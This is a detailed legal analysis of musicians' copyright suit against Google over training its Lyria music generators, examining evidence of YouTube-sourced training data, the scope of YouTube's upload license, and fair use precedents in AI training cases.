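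Google has also hinted that it trained on YouTube music. When asked about Lyria 3's training data, it claimed "the right to use" the music under its "terms of service, partner agreements, and applicable law". If Google had licensed all of the music, it would need to cite only the partner agreements. The terms of service are probably YouTube's, since those cover an enormous amount of music made by other people. But the statement is vague enough that Google could deny it refers to YouTube.

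Google has been more open about its other models:

- In April 2024, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, told Bloomberg that Google may use "some portion" of YouTube videos to train models like Gemini.
- Later that year, YouTube said in a blog post that it uses uploads to improve its products, "including through machine learning and AI applications".
- In June 2025, Google confirmed to CNBC that it trains Gemini and the video generator Veo 3 on YouTube videos. TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google's AI 'Responsibly'* adds that creators cannot opt out. Thubron reports that Google said it uses only a subset of videos and honors specific agreements with creators.

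The last qualification could help the musicians. Large rights holders are the most likely to have negotiated agreements, so if Google excludes videos because of such agreements, the subset would contain relatively more independent music. But Google hasn't said how it chooses the subset, and it could also favor popular videos.

O'Brien (2026) reports in *Google won't just admit it's feeding YouTube creators to its music AI*, an article for The Verge, that Google declined to comment when asked directly whether it had trained Lyria 3 on YouTube videos. O'Brien thinks it is safe to assume that it did, and that seems right. Google owns the largest obvious source of music, believes that its terms allow the use, and has already trained two other flagship models on YouTube. It would be strange to make an exception for the one model that is entirely about music, unless the labels had insisted.

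Google's silence adds little to this. Companies facing a lawsuit often refuse to comment, whatever the answer would have been.

### What the delays and the shelved tool show

Loevy & Loevy also cite Google's hesitation about releasing MusicLM as evidence. Agostinelli and colleagues acknowledged the risk of "potential misappropriation of creative content" in their paper and wrote that they had "no plans to release models at this point". Four months later, Google let the public try MusicLM through AI Test Kitchen, its site for experimental products.

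Google DeepMind and YouTube also built another music generator, Orca, for internal use. Business Insider reported in November 2024 that they had discussed sharing revenue with record labels but shelved the tool after running into copyright and legal concerns.

Both episodes are better evidence of what Google knew than of what it copied. The passage in the MusicLM paper concerns the music that users might generate, and the researchers responded to the risk by testing for memorized songs. They didn't write that their training music was unlicensed. Google could also present its decision not to release Orca as proof of caution. The evidence will be useful to the musicians later if they try to prove that Google infringed willfully, which can increase the damages, but it does little to help a judge decide whether Lyria 3 was trained on a Kogon album.

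### Does Lyria 3's singing give it away?

The musicians also point to the gap between Magenta RealTime's instrumentals and Lyria 3's polished vocals, which they put down to copyrighted recordings.

A model needs recordings of singers to sing well, but a large music collection wasn't enough for MusicLM. Google trained it on 280,000 hours of music, about one and a half times as much as Magenta RealTime had, and the musicians say this music was copyrighted. Yet Agostinelli and colleagues listed "vocal quality" among the things that still needed work. Either MusicLM's collection had too little singing or the training data wasn't the main obstacle. Lyria 3 has a different design, and Google had three more years to improve its methods before launching it.

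The argument also doesn't account for the possibility that Google trained Lyria 3 on songs it licensed from labels or recordings it commissioned from session singers, which might have produced equally good results. Only Google can isolate the effect of the data, because that would require training the same model twice, once on stock music and once on Lyria 3's collection.

### What the musicians must show before discovery

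Google's lawyers call the link to the plaintiffs' songs an "unsupported hypothesis" that rests only on the songs' presence on YouTube. This is a little unfair, because the complaint also relies on the papers, the press reports and Google's own statements. But that evidence concerns Google's training in general, and the lawyers are right that only the songs' presence on YouTube connects it to these eleven plaintiffs.

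They can't easily dispute the availability itself, because their license defense assumes that the musicians uploaded the songs.

A complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, but it doesn't have to prove anything. Plausible means more than possible, but not necessarily probable. The Supreme Court set this standard in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). In *Twombly*, customers accused telephone companies of conspiring not to compete, mainly because the companies had all stayed out of one another's territory. The Court dismissed the case because each company had good reasons to do that on its own.

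In *Swanson v. Citibank* (2010), the appeals court above Judge Harjani read the standard fairly generously, telling judges to ask whether the events could have happened, not whether they did. Courts also tend to be more lenient about allegations made on information and belief when only the defendant has the facts, as here.

A California case against Google shows how a court can apply the standard to AI training. In *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, the plaintiffs accused Google of copying creative works to train many models. In September 2025, Judge Eumi K. Lee dismissed the claims over ten of those models because the plaintiffs hadn't connected their works to them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Gemini wasn't one of the ten, and Lee allowed some of the infringement claims to continue.

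Lee's decision doesn't bind Harjani, but Google could use it to shorten the musicians' list of products. If Harjani went through the list model by model, Magenta RealTime would be the easiest to remove, because the musicians themselves say Google trained it on stock music. The research papers could support a claim about MusicLM, but only for plaintiffs whose songs are old enough. For the Lyria models, the musicians would have to rely on Billboard, the "right to use" statement and Google's use of YouTube for Gemini and Veo.

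That is probably enough for the plaintiffs whose music was clearly on YouTube. Unlike the telephone companies in *Twombly*, Google hasn't offered an innocent explanation for the facts, such as a licensed collection that excluded YouTube uploads. But the inference is weaker for an obscure single than for YouTube music in general, and a stricter judge could decline to infer that Google trained on the single.

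Two other California rulings show how much the details of a complaint matter. In 2026 a judge let YouTube creators proceed with a suit over ByteDance's video generator, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. The creators allege that ByteDance scraped millions of YouTube videos, and the judge found it plausible that this had harmed them. Another judge dismissed a privacy suit over Gemini because the plaintiffs gave too few specifics about the data Google had accessed, according to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*. That judge let the plaintiffs rewrite their complaint, which is also what would usually happen if Harjani found the musicians' allegations too thin.

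### What could settle the question

The musicians could search AudioSet for their own uploads without Google's help, because Google publishes it as a list of YouTube video IDs and timestamps. A match would show that MuLan's training data included a piece of that song. A match is unlikely, because AudioSet dates from 2017 and has only about a million music clips, but the search would take an afternoon. The musicians could also add their videos' upload dates and URLs to the complaint, which would at least answer the doubts about Mell.

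Google may have to take a position before it hands over any documents. If Harjani denies even part of the motion, Google must file an answer that admits or denies the remaining allegations. Defendants can say they don't know whether an allegation is true, but Google could hardly say that about its own training data. Its lawyers might still answer narrowly.

The most useful record would be the list of files in Lyria 3's training set. If Google stores such lists as video IDs, as it does for AudioSet, its engineers could look up the plaintiffs' uploads in minutes. They would also need to search by sound, since fans and distributors upload songs under other IDs. They could use Content ID's technology to fingerprint the plaintiffs' songs and compare them with the stored training audio. If Google no longer has the audio, the musicians would have to rely on download logs, lists of removed duplicates,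 or emails about which parts of YouTube to include.

An expert could also test the model directly. The usual method is to add noise to one of the plaintiffs' songs, have the model estimate the original, and measure the error. The expert then repeats this with songs the model can't have seen. If the error is consistently lower for the plaintiffs' songs, the model probably trained on some of them. The comparison songs have to be similar to the plaintiffs' songs, so the best ones would be unreleased tracks that the same musicians recorded around the same time.

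The effect is likely to be tiny for a song that appeared only a few times among millions in the training data. Averaging over 100 songs would cut the random error by a factor of about ten, but the result would apply to the group, not to any one song. A negative result would prove very little. The expert would also need access to the model's internal numbers, which Google's public products don't provide.

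The file list is therefore much stronger evidence than any test, and the musicians should expect a fight over it. Five days after Lee's ruling became news, Google (2025) opposed a request for more time from the plaintiffs in the California case, which was already more than two years old. Google argued that they "dramatically overstate the relevance of training data" to whether the case should become a class action.

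## Did musicians give permission by uploading to YouTube?

Anyone who uploads a song to YouTube gives Google a license so broad that it may well cover training a music generator. But Google hasn't shown that each of these musicians gave it that license, and at least some of their songs seem to have reached YouTube without the musicians uploading them.

A copyright owner who licenses a use generally can't sue the licensee for it. Google's only argument specifically against the direct-copying claims of the six plaintiffs with registered works is that it had a license. If Judge Harjani accepts that argument, those claims end before Google has to disclose any training files. If he rejects it, Google will probably fall back on fair use, the defense Suno, Udio and Anthropic have relied on, according to Net Influencer's *Google Claims YouTube's Terms of Service Authorized Its AI Music Training*.

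### The wording from 2006 to today

Under YouTube's *Terms of Service* (2023), the version now in force, people who upload something give YouTube a "worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free, sublicensable and transferable" license to use it. This includes the right to reproduce, distribute, display and perform it, and to prepare derivative works, which are new works based on it. "Non-exclusive" means the musician can still license the song to anyone else, and "sublicensable" means YouTube can extend its permission to others.

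Those uses cover all the conduct the musicians challenge in their four direct-copying counts. Cutting up a recording and saving it as tokens or latents is reproduction, and sending copies to a contractor is distribution. The list is also not exhaustive, because the terms define "including" as "including but not limited to".

The main dispute is over which purposes the license covers. It allows use "in connection with the Service and YouTube's (and its successors' and Affiliates') business", and the terms give promoting and redistributing the Service as an example.

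YouTube's license covers use in connection with both its service and its business, but each side quotes only one of the two. According to MLex, the musicians rely on the words "in connection with the service" and argue that they don't permit Google to feed music catalogs into a competing generator. In a footnote on older versions of the terms, Google's lawyers replace the reference to the service with an ellipsis and keep the reference to the business. The musicians' omission matters more because the business wording is the part that could cover Lyria.

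That half was already in YouTube's *Our Terms of Use Clarified* (2006), a blog post from a few months before Google bought the company.

| Version | The use must be in connection with | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| July 2006 | The website and the business of YouTube and its successor | No mention of affiliates; the license ends when the user deletes the video |
| January 2008 | The website and the business of YouTube, its successors and its affiliates | The license ends within a "commercially reasonable time" after deletion |
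| April 2012 | The Service and the business of YouTube, its successors and its affiliates | Another sentence licenses the user's rights "for publication on the Service" |
| December 2019 | Google's business, in its lawyers' paraphrase | Affiliates are the other companies in the Alphabet group |
| December 2023 | The Service and the business of YouTube, its successors and its affiliates | "YouTube" means Google LLC; the listed acts are only examples |

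The 2006 deletion rule comes from the copy of the post in YouTube's *News and Events*, and the later rule comes from Plagiarism Today's *TOS Showdown*. *Clause 24*, from Columbia Law School's Kernochan Center, reproduces a license that matches the parts of the 2008 version Google quotes, and rates the clause as neither the best nor the worst the center has seen. The best guide for 2012 is an archived copy of YouTube's *Terms of Service*, which was dated June 9, 2010 and was still on the site in August 2017. Google also gave the judge a January 2022 version but doesn't quote it in its argument.

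The musicians object that Google chose which version applies to them. This matters less than it might seem because all the published wordings include the word "business", but two differences could help people who uploaded before 2019.

In the 2010 text, the phrase "for publication on the Service" comes directly before the main license, and a musician could argue that it limits that license. Google would answer that the next sentence sets the scope, and that it mentions the business.

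The second issue is who received the license. Google's lawyers write that each plaintiff granted it to YouTube "and its 'Affiliates'", and Music Business Worldwide repeated this. In the published versions of the terms, though, uploaders grant the license only to YouTube, and affiliates appear only in the description of its purpose. This makes no difference under the current terms, which define YouTube as Google LLC, the company the musicians are suing. The 2010 terms have no such definition and include a statement that they give no rights to third parties. For songs uploaded under those terms, Google may need to show that YouTube passed its license on to Google. The license allows this, so it is probably easy to show, but Google would need evidence beyond the terms themselves.

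### Does "business" include building Lyria?

On a plain reading, the license that uploaders grant YouTube covers training Lyria. Google makes AI models and sells subscriptions to them, and it trained Lyria for that purpose. The rest of the current terms supports this reading. Uploaders also license their content to other YouTube users, but only for uses that a YouTube feature enables, and the terms add that users get no rights "independent of the Service". The terms could have limited YouTube's own license to the service in the same way, but they don't.

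Tubefilter's *Ask the Attorney* (2010) suggested rewriting the license clause in YouTube's terms so that YouTube could use videos "solely" to promote and redistribute the service. That edit would have been pointless if the clause already limited YouTube to those uses. Plagiarism Today found it scary that YouTube could license people's videos to almost anyone.

The musicians have a good reply, which is that Google's reading leaves almost no limit on how it can use uploads. Alphabet's companies do many things, and the current terms cover affiliates "now or in the future". If "business" means anything these companies ever do for money, Google could release Kogon's album itself or give it to an advertiser for free. That reading also seems to leave no reason for the terms to mention the service separately. The terms mention automated analysis of uploads, but for detecting infringement and abuse,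 not for training.

The terms choose California law, which helps the musicians. Under California's Civil Code, even a broadly worded contract covers only what the parties seem to have intended to agree on, and courts should read any remaining ambiguity against the side that wrote it. Judges can also consider outside evidence of what the words meant, even when the words look clear, if the contract could reasonably have the meaning that evidence supports. Such evidence could include the sign-up screen, YouTube's help pages and its promises to artists. Loevy & Loevy allege that artists deliver their music on the understanding that YouTube will host, promote and monetize it, and will not use it to make a rival product.

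Dream Track complicates the musicians' argument because it ran on the first Lyria and is part of YouTube. If Google copied songs to build that feature, it arguably used them "in connection with the Service", even under the musicians' narrow reading. Their argument is much stronger against Lyria 3 in the Gemini app and against ProducerAI, which people can use without using YouTube. Google would again have to rely on the word "business" to explain how a license for a YouTube feature extends to those products.

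### Old licenses and new technology

Courts have often had to decide whether an old license covers a technology that came later, and the results depend heavily on the wording.

In *Cohen v. Paramount* (1988), the owner of a song had licensed it for a 1969 film and allowed the film to be shown "by means of television". Paramount later sold the film on videocassette. The federal appeals court for California and other western states held that the license didn't cover videocassettes, partly because home video recorders were unknown to the parties in 1969.

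In *Boosey & Hawkes v. Disney* (1998), however, the federal appeals court in New York held that a 1939 license for music used in *Fantasia* was broad enough to cover videocassettes. Igor Stravinsky had licensed *The Rite of Spring* for use in a motion picture, letting Disney record it "in any manner, medium or form". The court also noted evidence that a small home-viewing market already existed in 1939. In 2001, a New York judge refused to stop a company from selling e-books, because the authors had given Random House only the right to publish their works "in book form".

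YouTube's license is much closer to Disney's than to the other two, because it doesn't restrict the technology and "business" is a wider purpose than "a motion picture". But all these cases were about delivering the same work to an audience in a new format. People who bought *Fantasia* on tape still heard Stravinsky, while Lyria's users hear generated music that may replace Kogon's. A judge could reasonably see that as a different kind of use, which the *Fantasia* ruling doesn't settle.

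If foreseeability matters, Google's argument is stronger for later uploads. Few musicians uploading in 2008 would have expected AI training. Google publicly launched its Magenta music project in 2016 and announced Lyria in November 2023. Kogon released singles in November 2024 and September 2025, and Directrix released five songs in July 2025. By then YouTube had said publicly that it used uploads in AI. A musician who uploaded songs that late would have a harder time arguing that AI training was unforeseeable, although the songs may also have come too late to be used in training some of Google's models.

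### YouTube's switch for outside companies

In December 2024, YouTube added a setting that lets creators allow outside companies to train AI on their videos. It is off by default. The setting doesn't apply to Google's own training, which creators have no similar way to refuse.

The setting is hard to reconcile with Google's argument. YouTube's license is sublicensable and transferable, so if training counts as part of YouTube's "business", the company could presumably sell OpenAI or Apple the right to train on everyone's videos without asking uploaders. Instead, it asks for their permission, which suggests that YouTube regards permission to train as separate from permission to host a video.

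Google could fairly answer that companies often ask for permission they don't strictly need, especially from people whose goodwill they depend on. It offered a setting for other companies' use of uploads but none for its own, which is at least consistent with believing it already had the right. YouTube had suggested as much a few months earlier, when it wrote that it used uploads "to improve the product experience for creators and viewers across YouTube and Google", as quoted by Net Influencer. That wording describes Dream Track fairly well, but it is a stretch to apply it to a song generator in the Gemini app.

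The setting is useful evidence for the musicians, but not very strong. It came long after many of their releases, so it can't show what anyone understood in 2015. The musicians' best reason to bring it up is that courts look at how a company acted under a contract before a dispute.

### How the songs got onto YouTube

The musicians' argument about who agreed to the terms is probably better than their argument about scope. Google's lawyers write that the plaintiffs "uploaded the underlying audio files directly", but the paragraphs they cite from the complaint don't support this. Those paragraphs describe the songs as available or distributed on YouTube, mostly without identifying who uploaded them.

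MLex's short summary of the opposition suggests that the musicians deny that they personally uploaded any work, accepted the version of YouTube's terms that Google selects, or had authority to bind every owner. They may mean only that their complaint doesn't admit these things. The difference matters because some of them may well have their own channels.

The license works quite differently depending on how a song arrived.

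Google's case is strongest against artists who upload their own music, because people can't publish on YouTube without accepting its terms. In *Ray v. Google*, a 2023 dispute over a YouTube channel, a federal court stated in its order that Robert Ray agreed to the terms when he created the channel. If Kogon uploaded his own recordings of his own songs, the license in those terms binds him, and only its scope is in doubt.

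Even then, YouTube's terms may not be the whole contract. After Ray's case moved to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, that court explained that people who want a share of advertising revenue must accept three agreements: YouTube's terms, the terms of its Partner Program and those of Google's AdSense. Google has given Harjani only YouTube's terms.

If Kogon uploaded each release when it came out, his 2015 and 2016 albums fall under YouTube's terms dated 2010, his 2022 EP under the January 2022 version, and his latest singles under the current one. Google says the version doesn't matter because users agreed to accept later revisions. The 2010 terms do include that agreement and treat continued use as acceptance. But the federal appeals court in California held in *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007) that a telephone company couldn't bind a customer to new terms just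 by posting them online without telling him. In the current terms, YouTube promises reasonable advance notice of most material changes and tells people who disagree to remove their content.

**Directrix** sends its music to YouTube and other platforms through a distributor, EmuBands, so the members may never have clicked on anything at YouTube. If so, EmuBands gave YouTube permission, probably under a commercial agreement rather than the ordinary terms, and it could pass on only the rights the band had given it. Google would need to produce both the band's contract with EmuBands and EmuBands' contract with YouTube, and it has produced neither. These contracts may be more or less favorable to the band than YouTube's ordinary terms. Interspace Music's *YouTube Asserts Broad License to Use Music Uploads for AI Training* notes that labels' agreements may deal with AI training specifically, and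 a distributor's could too.

Google could still argue that EmuBands acted as the band's agent. It could also look for a channel where the members posted their own videos.

Mell may not have uploaded anything to YouTube. The complaint's paragraph on his streaming services doesn't mention it. To show that the plaintiffs chose YouTube, Google's lawyers cite a paragraph of the complaint for every other musician or band, but none for Mell. For him, they have only the complaint's general allegation about all the plaintiffs.

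If his songs were never on YouTube, he gave Google no license, but he also loses the main reason to think Google trained on them. His case would be strongest if somebody else had uploaded them. For now, his missing copyright registrations are a bigger problem.

In American law, each co-owner of a song can grant a non-exclusive license without asking the others, but owes them a share of any profit from it. All four members of Directrix say they are songwriters and copyright owners of their material. If one of them uploaded a co-written song to a personal channel, that could stop all four from suing over uses that the license covers. Because YouTube's license is royalty-free, there might be no profit to share.

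Co-ownership is therefore less of an obstacle for Google than the musicians suggest by mentioning "every rights owner". However, the rule doesn't help Google if the uploader co-wrote the song but has no rights in the recording. And a co-writer who has signed away their rights may have nothing left to license. Fiennes co-wrote more than 80 songs for *Freefonix* but says he owns all the publishing and recording rights, so only he could license them or authorize someone else to do it. The complaint doesn't identify who uploaded the episodes to YouTube.

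A fan who posts Kogon's album without permission can't license it, whatever YouTube's terms say. YouTube makes uploaders promise that they have the necessary rights. If that promise is false, YouTube may have a claim against the fan, but it doesn't get Kogon's permission. A copyright owner who finds the upload and leaves it there might be consenting to the video staying up, but that is weak evidence of consent to AI training.

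Fan uploads could be a serious problem for Google, because software that collects millions of videos for training can't easily identify who owns the music in each one. Suppose Kogon uploaded a song himself but Google trained on a fan's copy. Google would argue that it had a license for the song either way. But the license covers "that Content", meaning what the uploader provided, and Kogon didn't provide the fan's video. The same objection applies to copies from outside YouTube, and the musicians allege that Google also took recordings from other platforms and lyrics as text. YouTube's terms are a poor defense to those claims unless a court decides that uploading a song once licenses the song itself, wherever Google finds it.

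Deleting a video also ends the license, after a commercially reasonable time. YouTube may then keep copies on its servers but may not display, distribute or perform them. If Google trained a later model on songs their owners had already removed, it would need some other justification. Deleting a song wouldn't undo earlier training.

### What the judge can decide now

At this early stage, Google needs Judge Harjani to accept that he can consider YouTube's terms, that these plaintiffs agreed to them, and that the terms clearly cover AI training.

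The judge can almost certainly read the current terms. Incorporation by reference lets him consider a document outside the complaint if the plaintiffs refer to it and it is central to their claims. The rule stops plaintiffs from quoting the helpful parts of a document and hiding the rest. Loevy & Loevy link to the terms and use them to show that Google runs YouTube, that the public may not copy its videos, and that YouTube keeps copies of deleted ones, so they can hardly object if Google quotes another part. Google has a weaker argument for the 2008, 2012, 2019 and 2022 versions because the complaint doesn't discuss them.

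But the text of the terms doesn't show who agreed to them, and the musicians are right that *Declaration of Andrew H. Schapiro* (Schapiro, 2026) doesn't either. Schapiro swears that five versions of the terms are true copies, but he doesn't say which plaintiff accepted which version, or when, and as an outside lawyer he probably couldn't.

Google's lawyers seemed to recognize the gap twelve days before they filed the motion. In the May *Joint Initial Status Report*, both sides listed among the "major factual issues" whether any of the musicians had put their own work on YouTube and accepted its terms, and whether doing so authorized the disputed uses. The report doesn't bind Google, but it is awkward for Google because the June motion asks a judge to decide a listed factual issue without evidence.

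A license is also an affirmative defense, so the defendant normally has to prove it. Plaintiffs don't have to disprove it in their complaint, and a judge can dismiss a case over it only if the complaint itself contains all the facts needed to establish the defense. If the musicians admitted accepting the terms, the burden of proof could shift to them, since courts often make the copyright owner prove that a use went beyond an admitted license. That may be why the musicians are so careful about what they admit.

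Google's lawyers say that courts "routinely" dismiss similar claims because of YouTube's terms. They cite two cases, and neither is very similar.

*Business Casual v. YouTube* (2022) is the better precedent. Business Casual made historical documentaries for its YouTube channel and accused RT, the Russian state broadcaster, of copying its footage into RT's own YouTube videos. It also sued YouTube for infringement. The court in New York relied on the license in YouTube's terms to dismiss copyright claims, so a judge can apply the license at this stage. But Business Casual ran its own channel, and its complaint was about videos on YouTube. Hosting videos is the most obvious thing the license covers, so the court didn't have to decide how far the word "business" in the license extends beyond hosting.

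*Enhanced Athlete v. Google* (2020) is hardly relevant. A fitness company sued because YouTube had removed its videos and closed its channels, and a court in California held that YouTube's terms of service allowed this. The dispute was about YouTube's right to remove videos, not its right to copy them. Google's lawyers describe the ruling in their brief only as dismissing a claim "based on YouTube's TOS".

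Other cases against Google follow the same pattern. In *Mercola.Com, LLC v. Google, LLC et al*, a California court read the terms and dismissed the case, but Joseph Mercola could not plausibly deny having accepted the terms, because he was suing for breach of them after YouTube closed his channel. *Ruling on Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (Nagala, 2024) concerns another dispute over removed videos, in which a federal judge in Connecticut had turned Google's motion to dismiss into one for summary judgment, the stage at which a judge looks at evidence, and Harjani could do the same.

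Google might win at that later stage, as it did more recently in *Rabin v. Google*. Users of the free version of Google Apps had sued when Google ended it. According to Cooley's *Google Secures Summary Judgment in Apps Class Action* (2026), the court certified a nationwide class in June 2025 and then adopted Google's reading of the contracts in full, which defeated the whole class at once. The ruling is a serious concern for the musicians because the judge considered the evidence and still held users to the terms they had accepted. But those terms were more specific than YouTube's license, which doesn't mention training. They let Google stop providing the software "at any time and for any reason".

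If the terms do bind the musicians, other clauses besides the license could also limit their claims. The current version requires disputes to go to courts in Santa Clara County, California, gives people a year to sue, and limits what Google owes to $500 or a year of the user's YouTube revenue, whichever is greater. Google used the terms to get Ray's case moved to California. Its motion against the musicians has no section on any of these clauses, but Google could try to raise them later. A court might refuse to apply some of them to deliberate infringement.

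Harjani probably won't use the license as a ground for dismissing the direct-copying claims. Even if he finds its wording clear, he could still lack proof that any particular plaintiff agreed to it. Kogon, Woulard and the Burjeks are the most vulnerable to the license defense if they uploaded their own music, and Directrix is the least vulnerable.

Google could clear up much of this with its records, which should show which account uploaded each song, when, and under which version of the terms. But if Google gave those records to Judge Harjani now, he would probably have to treat the motion as one for summary judgment, and the musicians would have a good argument for seeing some of Google's other files before he ruled.

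## If there was no license, would the training be fair use?

Google would have a serious fair use defense, though probably a weaker one than Anthropic and Meta had when authors sued them over books. Lyria produces the same kind of work it was trained on, and some of its users might otherwise have paid a musician. But the plaintiffs haven't yet shown that any of them lost a sale because of Lyria, and no US court is known to have ruled on whether training a music generator is fair use.

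Judges decide whether a use is fair by weighing four factors from the Copyright Act:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work.
3. How much of the work the defendant used, and how important that part was.
4. The effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

There is no formula for combining them. In practice, the first and fourth usually decide the case.

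### Why Google hasn't argued it yet

Google's lawyers listed fair use last among their six defenses in the May 2026 *Joint Initial Status Report* and left it out of their June motion to dismiss. That probably doesn't mean they doubt the defense, because Google has to prove fair use with evidence about what it copied, what its engineers did with the copies and what happened to the market afterwards. Lawyers for both sides named market harm as a major factual issue in the case.

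Judges occasionally decide fair use without such evidence. In *Brownmark Films v. Comedy Partners* (2012), the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind Judge Harjani, upheld the early dismissal of a suit over a *South Park* parody of a music video. A judge could decide that case by watching the two videos. The musicians suing Google object mainly to copies it allegedly made before Lyria generated anything, so a judge couldn't decide their case just by listening to Lyria's songs.

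Google seems to be preparing a fair use argument. Its legal team includes William Patry, a former Google copyright lawyer who wrote a treatise on fair use. If the direct-copying claims survive, Google will most likely make that argument at summary judgment.

### What courts have decided about AI training

| Case | What the company copied, and for what | Was it fair use? | Does competition from new works count as harm? |
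|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, June 2025 | Books, for a chatbot | Training yes, pirated library no | No |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, June 2025 | Books, for language models | Yes, on the evidence in that case | Yes, but the authors had no evidence |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, appeal decided September 2026 | Legal summaries, for a rival search engine | No | The product generated no new works |
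| *Concord v. Anthropic*, argued October 2026 | Song lyrics, for a chatbot | No known ruling | No known ruling |

In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup in San Francisco found that training Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, on three authors' books was highly transformative, meaning that Anthropic used the books for a new purpose and didn't just offer readers the same thing again. The authors hadn't claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books. As Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explained, Alsup treated Anthropic's library of pirated books separately and refused to excuse it, and Anthropic later settled.

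Alsup rejected the complaint about competition. Music Business Worldwide's *Court rules Anthropic's use of copyrighted books to train AI is fair* quotes him comparing AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which would also lead to "an explosion of competing works". He added that the Copyright Act doesn't exist to protect authors from competition.

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court rejected the comparison, because teaching children to write doesn't give anyone a machine that can produce countless competing works with almost no effort. Chhabria thought such a machine could reduce demand for the originals even if it never copied a sentence, an effect he called market dilution. He expected this argument to win in many cases, and he included songs among the works that AI could flood a market with.

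He still ruled for Meta. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found the use of the books so transformative that the thirteen authors had to win decisively on market harm, and they had no evidence of any. Musicians who sue now at least know that they need evidence of market harm.

The only known appeals court ruling on AI training went against the AI company. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write short summaries of points of law called headnotes. Ross Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build a competing search engine. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with passages from court opinions, and used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. In September 2026, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026)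 that this wasn't fair use, because Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

The musicians say much the same about Google, but their evidence is weaker than the evidence against Ross. Ross advertised its product against Westlaw, its executives hoped customers would switch, and some law firms did. Ross's search engine also didn't generate anything; it only returned passages from public court opinions. The judges stressed that the Ross case wasn't a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

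Madigan (2026), writing for a rights holders' group in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, thinks those companies have reason to worry anyway. The ruling does help the musicians in one way. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, the court focused on what the model was for and gave little weight to the fact that a model stood between the copying and the product. But the decision doesn't bind Harjani, and the question was close enough that the trial judge changed his mind, having mostly refused to rule for Thomson Reuters in 2023 (Jenner & Block, *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*).

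The US Copyright Office has come closer to addressing Lyria than any American judge. In May 2025 it released a pre-publication report on AI training, which concluded that some uses may qualify as fair and others may not, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) notes. In one example, a developer trains a model on recordings to generate new recordings that compete for the same listeners. The Office called this kind of use "at best, modestly transformative" and contrasted it with training a model to remove unwanted distortion from recordings. The Office also accepted market dilution as a form of harm, but acknowledged that courts hadn't yet done so.

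Judges don't have to follow the report, and President Trump fired the head of the Office the day after it came out. But the report is the most relevant official American analysis, and Harjani could find it persuasive.

### The lyrics case and the wait for a music ruling

The next decision may come in the lawsuit that Universal Music Group, Concord and ABKCO filed against Anthropic in October 2023 for training its language model, Claude, on song lyrics. The suit covers 499 works, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit*. In spring 2026 each side asked Judge Eumi K. Lee to rule in its favor without a trial. Konnath (2026) reports in *Anthropic Pushes Fair Use Defense In Music Cos.' IP Fight* that Anthropic compared Claude's training to the way people absorb the themes of what they read.

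At a hearing on October 21, Lee seemed receptive to Anthropic's defense. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she said "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI might be fair use. She was less friendly on October 30, when she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. No ruling is known as of early December 2026.

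Google would face the same problem with categories. Lyria might produce a song that repeats Kogon's chorus, a song in his style or a generic backing track, and a judge could see each differently. Lee's opinion will also matter to Google because she is hearing the California suit over its other AI models. But a win for Anthropic wouldn't guarantee one for Google, because people use Claude for many things besides lyrics and use Lyria only for music.

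The Munich court that ruled against Suno in July 2026 also rejected its fair use defense, according to The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights*. It isn't clear how much American law the judges applied. Before the ruling's text was public, Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026) relayed reports that they had found the training was not fair use under US law. Pinsent Masons writes that the court took jurisdiction over training done in the United States and applied German copyright law, which has no general fair use rule. The judges may have ruled under both countries' laws.

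The major labels' suit against Suno could produce the first American fair use ruling on a music generator, but not soon. As of March 2026, the fair use motions weren't due until January 8, 2027 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Summary judgment in UMG Recordings v. Suno pushed back*, 2026). A group of suits against OpenAI is further along. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google, calls those suits the most important opportunity yet to resolve whether AI training is fair use. On November 5, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) still described the question as unsettled.

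### Is turning songs into songs a new purpose?

The musicians' best precedent on the purpose of the use is *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023). Andy Warhol had made a portrait of Prince from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph, and his foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine. The Supreme Court held that this use had substantially the same purpose as the photograph, which Goldsmith could also have licensed to magazines. The musicians can argue that Google likewise used songs to supply songs. Loevy & Loevy point out that Google markets Lyria 3's output as "professional-grade", which makes it harder for Google to describe the product as a toy.

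Google's best precedent is *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), in which the federal appeals court in New York allowed it to scan millions of books without permission to build a search engine that showed users only snippets. Google can argue that it copied music for a similar reason, to extract information about how music works, and that Lyria's users don't hear Kogon's recording. No one owns chord progressions, tempos or styles, and human musicians also learn them from other people's records.

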